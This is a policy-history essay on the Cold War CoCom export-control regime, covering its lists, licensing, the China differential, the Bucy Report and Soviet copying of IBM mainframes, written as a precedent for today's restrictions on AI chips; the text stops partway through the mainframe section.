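# Cold War CoCom technology controls as a precedent for AI chip restrictions

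## What CoCom was and how it worked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on what their firms could not sell to communist countries. It operated from 1950 to 1994. It returned to policy debate after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips, including those used to train AI models, and of the machines that make such chips. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, concluded from CoCom's history that such controls are futile unless allies join them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that CoCom's lists grew, controlled goods still reached communist countries and members quarrelled, even though conditions were easier than today's.

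### Founding and membership

The American part of the system began in 1940 as a war measure, when Congress gave the president power to stop exports of military value. Congress kept renewing that power for short periods, apparently expecting to let it lapse. By 1949, the Soviet Union's conduct in Eastern Europe had increased support for keeping the controls, as had the memory that American firms had traded freely with Japan almost until the outbreak of war. The Export Control Act of 1949 carried the wartime power into peacetime, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The executive branch could decide which goods needed a licence, run the licensing and punish offenders, with little of the public consultation that other regulations required.

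American law could not stop a British or French firm from filling an order that an American firm had to refuse. Britain and France therefore opened talks with the other Europeans about a common list of restricted goods. This suited American officials, who thought more governments would agree if Britain led. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, dates the agreed lists to January 1950. The fullest early account, *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress, dates the framework to November 1949 and the start of work to 1 January 1950.

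CoCom's first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in CoCom's last decade or so, bringing the total to 17. Iceland was the only Cold War NATO member that never joined. Neutral countries also stayed out, but Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods on the lists, cooperated with CoCom informally and not always predictably.

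No treaty bound CoCom's members. Their arrangement was usually called a "gentlemen's agreement", and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed. A Consultative Group of ministers was supposed to set policy, but it soon stopped meeting. That left the committee itself, where mid-level diplomats and technical specialists met in permanent session. In the 1950s, a sister committee, ChinCom, covered China.

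CoCom was possible only because it was secret. Several European governments doubted that the embargo was legal, some had large communist parties at home, and all of them traded with the East and could expect retaliation. Casey recounts that the United States disclosed CoCom's existence only in 1953, to answer critics in Congress who thought the allies were doing nothing. The lists were kept secret to the end, but anyone could work out roughly what they covered by taking the American control list and removing the items marked as controlled by the United States alone. As late as 1979, West German officials believed that a vote on CoCom in national parliaments would probably destroy it.

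At first, American aid largely held CoCom together. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totalled about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, a US law of 1951, threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped forbidden goods. The US never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted another 39 years, so aid cannot fully explain its survival. Casey, following the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, argues that sharing information also helped, because each government could see what the others were refusing to sell and worried less that a neighbour would quietly take the business.

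Every decision required unanimity, including what went on the lists, which countries the embargo applied to and whether a particular sale could go ahead. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) defines unanimity in practice as the absence of dissent, so a government could let a decision pass without supporting it.

### The three lists

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. The first two caused little argument, since nobody in the alliance wanted to sell the Soviet Union tanks or reactor fuel. Nearly all the work went into the industrial list, which covered dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. Jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers were typical entries.

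For much of CoCom's life, the industrial list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell anything on List I without CoCom's permission. They could sell goods on List II up to a fixed quantity. They could sell goods on List III freely, provided that the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to Paris.

The length of CoCom's list changed with political conditions. It had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and to 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150 in the 1970s. Two researchers estimated these figures from published national lists and private interviews. The number of entries is a crude measure because a single entry could cover one instrument or a whole class of machines. Much of the argument at the periodic reviews was about technical parameters, such as how fast or precise a machine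 had to be for the embargo to cover it. These arguments reflected a disagreement over what the lists were for.

Because CoCom required unanimity, one member could keep an item on the list after all the others had stopped believing in the control. A National Academies panel argued in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) that the others would then support the control in name only and enforce it loosely, which damaged the credibility of the rest of the list. The panel wanted to keep unanimity for adding items but drop it for removing them.

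### One application, from the firm to the licence

Suppose a West German firm wants to sell a computer to a Soviet steelworks in 1977. It applies to its own government in Bonn, where officials compare the machine's specifications with the list. If the machine falls below the limits, Bonn can decide alone. The National Academies describe the grades of control that existed by 1991: for some entries, national governments could decide at their own discretion; for others, a sale would receive "favorable consideration" if the buyer and the use were suitable; and the rest were under a general embargo, so a sale needed an exception from CoCom.

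The sale of this computer needs an exception. The West German government must first decide whether it supports the sale, because only a government can bring a case to CoCom in Paris. If it does not, the application goes no further and no other member hears of it. If it does, the West German delegation submits the case with a description of the machine, the buyer and the intended use.

The delegates met weekly in Paris, but the substantive review took place in their capitals. In Washington, a case went to the State Department and then to a working group of officials from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If they could not agree, the case went up through two more committees. Smaller countries had fewer experts and often asked their own industry for technical advice, which added to suspicions that rival firms were reading the case files.

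CoCom's rules gave members 18 days to answer an export request, then an automatic two-week extension, then further weeks if the applicant's government consented. The United States regularly missed these deadlines, and some of its officials did not know they existed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States withheld its opinion on more cases than other members did, and for longer.

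Any member can object or ask for conditions, such as a less powerful model or limits on who may use the machine. If nobody objects in the end, CoCom tells the West German government, which issues the licence itself. West Germany also enforces the controls under its own law.

West Germany can get around another member's objection in two ways. It can declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway. Governments did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first thirty years, by one State Department official's count. Or it can keep a delicate case away from the committee and settle it with other governments at the highest level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

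### How exceptions grew under détente

During détente, the easing of East-West tension from the late 1960s through the 1970s, exceptions became a routine channel of trade. The value of the sales that CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970, $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about four-fifths over the decade, so the real increase was roughly elevenfold. Computers made up much of this trade, with approved sales rising from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

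The Office of Technology Assessment also reproduced a count of the requests by outcome. The last two columns omit cases that members withdrew or had not yet settled.

| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

CoCom refused about 2 per cent of the requests it received over the four years. This rate is a poor measure of how much trade the embargo stopped or deterred, because governments had already weeded out the cases they thought hopeless or dangerous, and firms did not like to waste months on an application that would fail.

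The United States had the strictest views on the embargo but also made the most requests to relax it, mostly because American firms led the world in computers. In 1977 it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed. The count shows no refused requests from American firms in any of the four years. Europeans took this as proof that Washington blocked their sales and approved its own. A more innocent explanation is that American applications had already passed a harsh review at home. The National Academies' 1987 panel looked for evidence, especially during its visits to Europe and Asia, that the United States used the procedure for commercial advantage. It found none, but the suspicion still did damage.

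The growth in exceptions to the general embargo stopped, at least for Soviet buyers, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and the United States persuaded its partners to allow them none. In the 1980s, most American requests for exceptions concerned China.

### No inspectors and no penalties

Each member enforced CoCom's agreed list through its own laws and decided how many staff to assign to the work, and some assigned few. CoCom itself could not inspect factories, fine firms or punish governments.

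Members also interpreted the same list differently. One government might restrict the export of a machine near a technical limit while another allowed it. The National Academies noted that when American firms were in doubt, they tended to apply for a licence or turn down the order, whereas foreign firms were more likely to ship. American executives told the Office of Technology Assessment that French, Japanese and West German competitors evaded the rules. French officials denied it and accused Britain instead. The office judged most of the American evidence circumstantial or anecdotal, which was a fair assessment in 1979. But after the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale came to light, investigators in several allied countries found offences in the late 1980s.

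The larger weakness was diversion through countries outside CoCom. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden user, usually through a third country or a front company. For example, a Soviet buyer who could not order a machine from Munich might have a trading company in a neutral country order it instead. Exporting governments relied mainly on documents to prevent this. They could ask the importer's government for an import certificate before licensing the sale and for confirmation of delivery afterwards. The certificate usually included a pledge that the goods would not be sent on to a forbidden country. Exporting governments could also demand a signed statement of the intended use or check on the buyer directly.

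Few members made such checks, and all of them asked for the certificates from only a handful of countries outside CoCom. The National Academies called the monitoring of third countries the weakest link in the system. One American official conceded that the signed end-use letters might not achieve much, but said "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

CoCom benefited from the fact that the two blocs traded little to begin with, partly because Stalin had kept the Eastern bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that this isolation acted as an export barrier of its own and left Western officials with a manageable job.

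### American controls that followed the goods

The United States did not trust its partners' enforcement, so it added its own controls. Under re-export control, an American product stays subject to American licensing after it leaves the country. A French firm that wanted to resell an American computer to Poland had to apply to the US Commerce Department, just as an American firm would, and also meet any French requirements. The United States claimed authority if the product came from the United States, if it contained or used American products or technology, or if the exporter was American or under American ownership or control.

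A minimum-content rule limits the claim over American parts, since a foreign machine might contain only one. A foreign-made product falls under US control only if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value.

The foreign direct product rule reaches further because it applies to goods based on how they were made, not what they contain. As Casey explains, it allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, to forbid a foreign manufacturer to export goods that are the direct product of controlled American technology or software. Newer versions also cover goods from a plant that uses such technology. A chip made with American tools in an Asian factory may therefore need an American licence even if it contains no American parts. The rule dates from the Cold War but is used far more now than it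 was then.

No other CoCom member had comparable re-export rules. The rest assumed that a country with decent controls of its own would control the goods it received. They had tolerated the American system in the early years because the United States was the only source of much advanced technology and was paying for their recovery. By the 1980s neither was true, and most of the European officials and executives whom the National Academies consulted for their 1991 study regarded the re-export rules as an unnecessary intrusion. The open dispute about American jurisdiction had come in 1982, over a Siberian gas pipeline.

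The 1987 panel's objections were more practical. If the local government could not stop a bad sale, officials in Washington were unlikely to do better. The allies also now made equally advanced goods with no American content, which the rules on resale and content did not cover. This second objection would be weaker in any industry where every producer relied on American tools.

### Dissolution and the Wassenaar Arrangement

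In June 1990 CoCom's members agreed to replace the industrial list with a new "core list", and they began to ease the terms for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many allies saw the committee as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. CoCom ceased work on 31 March 1994. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, the members kept their existing controls, each at its own discretion, until a successor with 33 participants took effect in September 1996.

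That successor was the Wassenaar Arrangement. Like CoCom, it has a common list of arms and dual-use goods and no treaty behind it, but it works quite differently. John Holum, a senior State Department adviser, told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM". The agreement names no target, though most of its founders had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind. It also gives participants no veto over each other's sales. Each participant decides for itself whether to license an export, and at most must notify the others or, if one of them has already refused the same sale, consult.

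Wassenaar still requires unanimity to change the list or admit new participants. It now has 42 participants, including Russia. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has obstructed updates to the list as its relations with the West have worsened. China has never joined, and the participants have never agreed to treat it as a target. When the United States decided in 2022 to keep advanced chips from China, it had no standing committee of allies to take the proposal to, and it acted first and negotiated afterwards.

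## What the controls were for, and how China was treated

CoCom's members agreed that they should not help arm the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about how much trade that ruled out. Most of the allies accepted military denial, which meant restricting trade to keep specific military capabilities from a rival, or delay them, for as long as the rivalry lasted. Parts of the US government also wanted, especially when a war seemed close, to use economic warfare, which meant restricting trade to weaken the rival's whole economy.

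Officials usually described the target as the Soviet bloc's "war potential", a phrase that suited either aim. According to the CIA's *Processing and Manufacturing*, the United States began restricting strategic exports to the bloc in March 1948 to impair its war potential. Jet engines plainly add to a country's war potential, but so do copper and, arguably, the wool used in army greatcoats.

Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argued that governments that set out to reduce an enemy's war potential in both world wars ended up embargoing almost everything, because very few goods are irrelevant to it. By the same logic, if Western leaders really believed that the Kremlin was bent on aggressive expansion, they should have cut off all trade with Eastern Europe. Førland thought Western Europe's governments held back probably because they feared the political and economic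 repercussions. He applied the term "economic warfare" to CoCom as a whole, a wider use than the one here, because its members wanted to weaken the Soviet military, not to coerce Soviet leaders into behaving differently. American governments did not always distinguish between these two aims.

### The Korean War and the case for a total embargo

CoCom's industrial list more than tripled between late 1949 and early 1952. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, officials in Washington considered a much tighter embargo. The National Security Council's executive secretary sent its members two studies of how much damage such an embargo could do (Lay, 1951, *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Lay)*).

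In one plan for economic warfare, the State Department's intelligence analysts separated goods whose loss would cut the Soviet bloc's existing production from goods whose loss would slow its growth. The first group included tin, copper, industrial diamonds, ball bearings and spare parts. It also included cotton and wool, because the analysts expected a fibre embargo to reduce Soviet textile output by 10 to 15 per cent. Oil-drilling equipment, power generators and complex machine tools mattered more for growth. Few of the items in the plan were weapons in any ordinary sense.

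But the analysts doubted it would achieve much. The bloc had imported about $1.7 billion of goods from the West in 1950, little more than 1 per cent of its own output. Its planners could find substitutes, and within a few years they could move workers and capital to relieve the worst shortages. They could also spread the losses across the economy so no factory went bankrupt. Covert traders were already supplying some of the goods on Western control lists at high prices.

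The Economic Cooperation Administration, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, wrote the other study and was blunter. Its officials concluded that "economic warfare cannot be a decisive weapon" against either the Soviet bloc or China. They compared a ban on all machinery, capital equipment and essential raw materials with a policy of selective controls. They saw much to recommend the broad ban if war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and would begin within a year. Over any longer period they preferred selective controls, with growing emphasis on goods that took a lot of skilled labour to make, because the bloc's worst shortage was of skilled labour. They estimated that the broad ban would directly cost friendly countries about $500 million a year, and thought there would probably be "no turning back short of military war".

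The choice between the two aims therefore depended partly on the time horizon. A broad embargo does most of its damage before the target adjusts, so it suits a government that expects a decisive event soon. A government that expects decades of rivalry needs controls that its allies will tolerate for that long.

NSC 104/2, a draft policy written by the National Security Council staff in spring 1951, proposed selective controls on exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, with steady pressure on the allies to add more items. It also suggested that Washington consider buying up scarce materials to keep them from the bloc. The draft proposed continuing the complete American ban on exports to China and North Korea. It quoted an existing agreement among CoCom's members not to defeat the embargo by exporting design data, manufacturing technique or technical assistance. Concern about know-how,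 which dominated American policy in the late 1970s, was present almost from the beginning.

### The cuts of 1954 and the narrower embargo

By mid-1953 an armistice in Korea was close and American aid to Europe was shrinking. When the National Security Council reviewed the embargo on 4 June 1953, Harold Stassen, the official in charge of foreign aid, said it was basically a question of how to deal with America's friends, since Moscow was using trade to divide them. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the United States had made the allies comply by threatening to cut off aid. He thought that, with less aid to cut off, the United States should let them trade more freely with Eastern Europe and hold back only the top strategic items. President Eisenhower said that policy should depend on which side gained more from the trade. Nobody in the recorded discussion of trade argued that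 the Soviet Union had become less dangerous.

The policy that followed in July, NSC 152/2, appears in part in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It called for selective control of exports that "contribute significantly to the war potential of the Soviet bloc", and for the greatest "net security advantage" from the trade that continued. The word "net" marked a retreat from economic warfare, because it let officials count the West's gains from a sale as well as the Soviets'.

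The administration had to defend this policy to members of Congress and others who believed that anything that helped the Soviet economy also helped the Soviet army. *East West Trade Trends*, its report to Congress under the Battle Act for the second half of 1953, said the critics would be right in an actual war. Short of war, it argued, trade also benefited the West commercially, and the task was to gain those benefits without speeding up the growth of Soviet military power. This gave officials no formula for the hard cases that reached CoCom in Paris, which involved goods less plainly military than a jet plane but less plainly civilian than a suit of clothing.

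CoCom cut the list by two-fifths between January 1952 and August 1954, and cut it again in 1958. Eisenhower, who considered most of the controls on Soviet trade silly, would have gone further. After Dulles spoke on the subject at a later Council meeting, Eisenhower remarked that somebody had supported his position for the first time in five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the embargo of the 1960s as narrow, limited to militarily significant goods, and judges that CoCom worked reasonably well on that basis.

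American interest in the wider aim revived whenever the Soviet threat seemed to grow. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, US officials again wanted controls that would undermine the Soviet "war economy", and they pressed the allies to follow. Under Carter and Reagan, Washington also restricted exports in response to Soviet conduct, including the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the president power to restrict exports for foreign policy reasons. Firms complained of "light switch" diplomacy, and the other members refused to let CoCom become a political instrument. Førland's description of an embargo never meant to coerce therefore fits CoCom better than it fits American export policy.

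### The Bucy Report

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a group of industrialists and officials which exports most helped Soviet forces catch up. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the group, and specialists from firms such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), soon became known as the Bucy Report.

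Its central claim was that know-how matters far more than products. Buying a machine gives a country the use of it, but learning to design and manufacture the machine lets the country go on to make better ones, and the seller can never take that knowledge back. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by their effectiveness, and those in which the seller taught the buyer more actively came out on top. The top places went to turnkey factories, which a seller builds and hands over ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. Near the bottom were sales of products without detailed operating and maintenance data, commercial brochures, and trade exhibits.

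The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently produced it. It still wanted tight control of some equipment, above all "keystone" machines, the specialised machines that complete a production line otherwise made up of general-purpose tools. It had little faith in promises about end use, because a factory that can make military components can do so regardless of what its owner has promised.

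The advice suited many of the task force's members, who came from companies that wanted to sell products and keep their know-how from competitors. But the task force also criticized industry. In three of the four industries, it found a pattern of firms selling know-how that others in the same industry regarded as proprietary.

The report also contains the fullest account of lead time, the number of years one side is ahead of the other in a given technology. The task force called it "extremely perishable". The leading country has to work out each improvement for itself, while the follower makes its own improvements and also picks up what has become common knowledge. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same rate, the gap shrinks each year by the amount the follower gains from common knowledge. Export controls can reduce that gain but cannot eliminate it.

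The task force concluded that when both countries were making small improvements along the same path, the gap between them would narrow whatever the controls. It said officials should withhold a technology until the gap was so small that a sale would give the buyer little, and then allow the sale. Occasionally a country made a revolutionary advance, a conceptual break that moved it onto a higher path. Such an advance was easier to protect because few people understood it at first and its owners knew its value, and the task force wanted to deny every key element of it. The task force considered vigorous research at home as important to lead time as the controls.

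### From know-how to personal computers

The task force wanted the government to examine transfers of know-how much more strictly and, in return, to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list and approve most sales of products. It hoped that allies would cooperate more readily if the controls covered only a few important things.

The Pentagon took up the stricter half of the bargain in the late 1970s, when it drew up the Military Critical Technologies List. *Hard Then, Harder Now* lists computer networking, software, sensors, advanced optics and directed energy among the fifteen broad areas it covered. An official can ask who is buying a product and what it can do, but software skills and networking methods serve both banks and air defence systems, so a list of critical technologies reaches much further into the civilian economy than a list of critical goods. The United States then tried to bring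 the wider controls into CoCom. According to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1979), the allies were already unhappy with what they saw as American inflexibility about what to control.

Bucy's task force remarked that widespread use of computers, even for commercial purposes, improved the Soviets' "cultural" preparedness to exploit advanced technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats this as an argument for controlling personal computers. In its Defense Science Board report, however, the task force made the remark while arguing that safeguards on computer sales cannot do what officials expect. Inspectors might catch a steelworks doing weapons calculations at night, but they could not stop it from training programmers who later went to work for the military. The task force did not ask for a ban on ordinary computers, and its advice on product sales favored looser controls.

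Still, it is hard to see where the argument about preparedness stops, because if practice with computers is a strategic gain, every computer counts. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including models in common commercial use. The Defense Department insisted on keeping those controls in the 1980s, although, as *The Economist* pointed out, anybody could buy the machines "at a thousand different places". Domestic politics also helped to preserve the controls. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, and officials learned to restrict sales when in doubt. Controlling computers that the Soviets could buy in many shops did little to preserve lead time, which was the original reason Bucy's group wanted controls.

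### The harsher embargo on China

China's treatment depended even more on politics than the Soviet Union's did. According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, State Department official Troy Perkins argued in November 1950 that all-out economic warfare against China would require a ban on Chinese goods as well as Soviet-level controls and an oil embargo, and that the effect would be marginal if the United States acted alone. The United States imposed a complete embargo that December. The Marshall Plan officials who had rejected a broad embargo on the Soviet Union were more willing to consider one for China, and hoped that the Western nations would agree on "a complete quarantine of China from the technology of the West".

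From 1952, ChinCom, CoCom's sister committee, ran an embargo on China that covered many goods its members could legally sell to the Soviet Union. Officials called these extra restrictions the "China differential". Their obvious flaw was that a Polish or Soviet trading organisation could buy the goods and send them on to China.

In January 1955 the American intelligence agencies concluded, in the CIA's *Controls on Trade with Communist China* (1955), that the controls had not significantly hindered China in obtaining essential goods. The controls had made those goods harder and more expensive to get and had deprived China of some export markets, a loss of roughly $200 million a year. With that money China could have bought 50 per cent more capital goods, which it badly needed. The differential had largely failed as military denial but was having some effect as economic warfare. At least one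 review, the CIA's *Part B Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists*, judged it as economic warfare, considering for each item whether getting round the control imposed "a significant economic cost".

The differential also had diplomatic uses. Dulles told the Council in June 1953 that the embargo seemed to be hurting China and might be one reason Beijing wanted an armistice. He wanted to keep it as leverage for the political negotiations to follow, since the United States had few other sources of it. NSC 152/2 gave a reason closer to punishment, that China was "a military aggressor". In 1955 the intelligence agencies predicted that neither keeping the controls nor relaxing them would have much effect on China's foreign policy, at least for the next few years. Keeping them would, however, cause growing irritation between the United States and its allies.

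The irritation led to negotiations in 1957. Britain, Japan, France and West Germany had trading interests in China, and several governments also objected on principle to treating it differently from the Soviet Union. They had been making more use of ChinCom's exceptions, which reached $79 million in 1956. On 7 May, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), France proposed a plan to end the differential within a year. The United States offered to drop many items if the others would tighten control of the rest. Most members, including the United States, came to support a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 27 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that the committee was meeting that day to try again (Hansard, 1957).

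Three days later Britain adopted the Soviet list for its trade with China, which ended the differential for Britain. The reaction in Washington was mild. Eisenhower told reporters on 5 June that he did not see much advantage in keeping the differential, though he did not call for abolishing it completely. Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that he was happy to find the split had caused little trouble in Congress or the press.

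CoCom's other members abandoned the original differential too, while the United States kept its total embargo for another 14 years. In its June 1957 memorandum, the CIA estimated that relaxing the controls would let China import between $35 million and $190 million more a year. Much of the upper figure depended on the United States also lifting its embargo and on China dropping its own restrictions on trade with Japan. China's trade with the non-communist world totaled nearly $1 billion in 1956, so even the upper figure was not a large sum to quarrel with allies over.

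### China as a counterweight to Moscow

The differential returned in a smaller form. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) reports that in 1969 CoCom's members eased licensing for 42 items going to the Soviet Union but not for the same items going to China. They wanted to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. As part of his opening to China, President Nixon then lifted the American embargo on non-strategic goods in April 1971, and CoCom's members agreed to abolish ChinCom in January 1972. By March 1975 they had removed every item except computers from the differential.

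Commercial interests drove much of this. Japanese, French and British firms wanted Chinese customers, and State Department officials noticed that the differential hurt American firms most because their machines were the most advanced. President Ford tried to treat China and the Soviet Union alike. In 1975 his administration refused to let Burroughs sell its B-7700 computer to China, although Burroughs said the machine was no more capable than computers already sold to the Soviet Union.

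The Ford administration approved the sale of a comparable machine a year later, in October 1976. The French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data wanted to sell China a Cyber 172 to process seismic data for offshore oil exploration. China would not accept American inspectors, so Control Data proposed keeping a technician on site for eighteen months, without unrestricted access to the computer. Diversion was less of a worry than it had been with the B-7700 because the computer was meant for a single use. But senior officials described the approval as a gesture of support for the new Chinese leaders, following Mao's death the month before.

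After the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, and as American relations with Moscow deteriorated, Washington stopped treating China and the Soviet Union equally. The Pentagon revised its guidelines that October to allow approval of some computers for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union. The State Department encouraged allies to settle sensitive sales to China directly with Washington rather than discuss them in CoCom. Because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the other members broadly accepted in the spring of 1980 that China should have easier terms. In May 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve two large computers for China, the IBM 3033 and the Hitachi M-180, which Gong describes as sophisticated enough to facilitate nuclear development. In 1969, CoCom had kept special restrictions on China to obstruct its nuclear programme.

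The controls on China tightened and loosened with the Korean armistice talks, Nixon's visit, Mao's death and the invasion of Afghanistan, and hardly at all with changes in what the technology could do. This makes the 1980 relaxation harder to defend as military denial, though there is a case for it. The harm a computer can do depends on who has it, and in its new guidelines the Pentagon told officials to consider how a sale would affect the military balance. A stronger China also tied down Soviet forces. But know-how can't be taken back once it is shared, as Bucy's task force had warned, and alignments can change. The officials who relaxed the rules took the risk that China would become the main rival while the knowledge was still useful to it.

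### What a few years of lead time was worth

The officials who ran the Cold War embargo described its aim as hindering and delaying an adversary's access to technology. In 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* stated the aim as cooperating with allies to "impede" the Warsaw Pact in acquiring technology that would strengthen its forces. Ellen Frost, a Pentagon official quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow*, said that delaying an adversary's access to vital technologies served the defence interest of "precious lead time". Part of the case for AI chip controls instead assumes a decisive race, in which the first side to reach some capability gains an advantage that the other cannot overcome.

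The Pentagon tried to put a dollar value on the lead time that the controls gave the West. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported the results of Defense Department studies. They estimated that free access to the forbidden technology would be worth $500 million to $1 billion a year to the Soviet armed forces, and that the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to match the Soviet gains. These estimates deserve little trust. Both ends of the American range are 14.6 times the Soviet figure, which suggests that someone applied a fixed multiplier, and the Pentagon was the department that most wanted strict controls. But they do show that officials saw lead time as a way for the West to keep its military advantage for less money.

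That kind of benefit does not depend on an end date. Suppose that controls keep Soviet fighter radars four years further behind Western ones than they would otherwise be. In 1975 Western pilots face the radars they would otherwise have faced in 1971, and in 1985 they face those of 1981. The West benefits every year that the delay lasts, and it has still benefited in the earlier years if the controls fail in 1986. In a decisive race, the same four years could be worth almost everything if the race ended during them, but very little if it ended later.

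NSC 104/2, the Bucy Report and the objectives of NSC 152/2 name neither a date by which the West had to be ahead nor a capability that would settle the rivalry for good. The nearest thing to a deadline is the hypothetical war within a year that Marshall Plan officials raised to explain why they preferred selective controls in the absence of such a war. The Bucy Report's revolutionary advances come closest to a decisive capability, but the task force expected the knowledge behind them to spread eventually and wanted continued research to produce the next advance. In the 1940s the atomic bomb was the obvious candidate for a decisive capability, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a few months before CoCom began work.

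## Mainframes: the Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

Computers made up most of the sales that CoCom approved by exception in 1977, but the Soviet Union built far more computers than it bought. From the late 1960s, its engineers designed their main line of general-purpose computers, Ryad, to match the American IBM System/360. Both were mainframes, the large computers that governments and companies used for accounts, records and planning.

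### Soviet computers before the copy

Soviet engineers began close behind the leaders. In 1951 they had the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, two years after Britain's, and in 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. According to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), Soviet officials continued to treat computers as machines for scientific calculation, while American firms found a much larger use for them in data processing. The American firms had not foreseen this market either, but they had salesmen and business customers to learn from, and Soviet factories did not.

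The best original Soviet design was the BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. Until 1973 its central processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 but much less powerful than the CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Its memory was slow and too small, and it lacked reliable peripherals such as printers, card readers, tapes and disks. Goodman counted just over 150 BESM-6s built between 1965 and 1977.

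Other production runs were also small by American standards. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor, the M-220, over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963.

Few of the Soviet models could run each other's programs. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who later led the Ryad project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that 26 institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment in the mid-1960s, with no common standards. Users had to maintain their own machines and often modified them, so a program written for one might not run on another of the same model. Most programmers worked in machine language, the numeric code built into each type of computer, because the computers had too little memory for easier languages. In 1969 the mathematician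 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the state commission on computing, estimated that the country's stock of software was roughly at the American level of 1960.

### Why Soviet planners chose IBM's design

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of small and large computers that could run the same programs. The models shared an architecture, meaning the instructions that programs can use, the format of the data and the connections to other devices. Another manufacturer can build machines with the same architecture from quite different circuits, and they will run programs written for the original.

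In 1966 Mikhail Sulim, head of the computer directorate at the Ministry of Radio Industry, commissioned plans for a Soviet family of this kind. Lebedev's institute was the first choice to lead the work, but its scientists were sceptical about both the structure of IBM's machines and the idea of compatibility. Vladimir Levin took over the preliminary design in 1967. He writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that each designer still saw unrealised possibilities in his own machines.

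A commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture in January 1967, mainly so the new computers could run software IBM and its customers had already written. Soviet mathematicians had also found that System/360 programs used a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for the BESM-6. The government approved the programme that December, and Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland later joined it.

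The choice of IBM came under attack again in 1969. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the earlier Soviet Ural computers, wanted to follow the British ICL System 4 or the German Siemens 4004 instead. Both came from a design by the American firm RCA, which had adopted IBM's architecture. Rameev argued that the Soviet Union could buy these machines and that the European firms were ready to help. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, reported that ICL had sold the Soviets four System 4 installations for nearly $5.7 million. Sulim and many others, including scientists at Lebedev's institute, supported Rameev.

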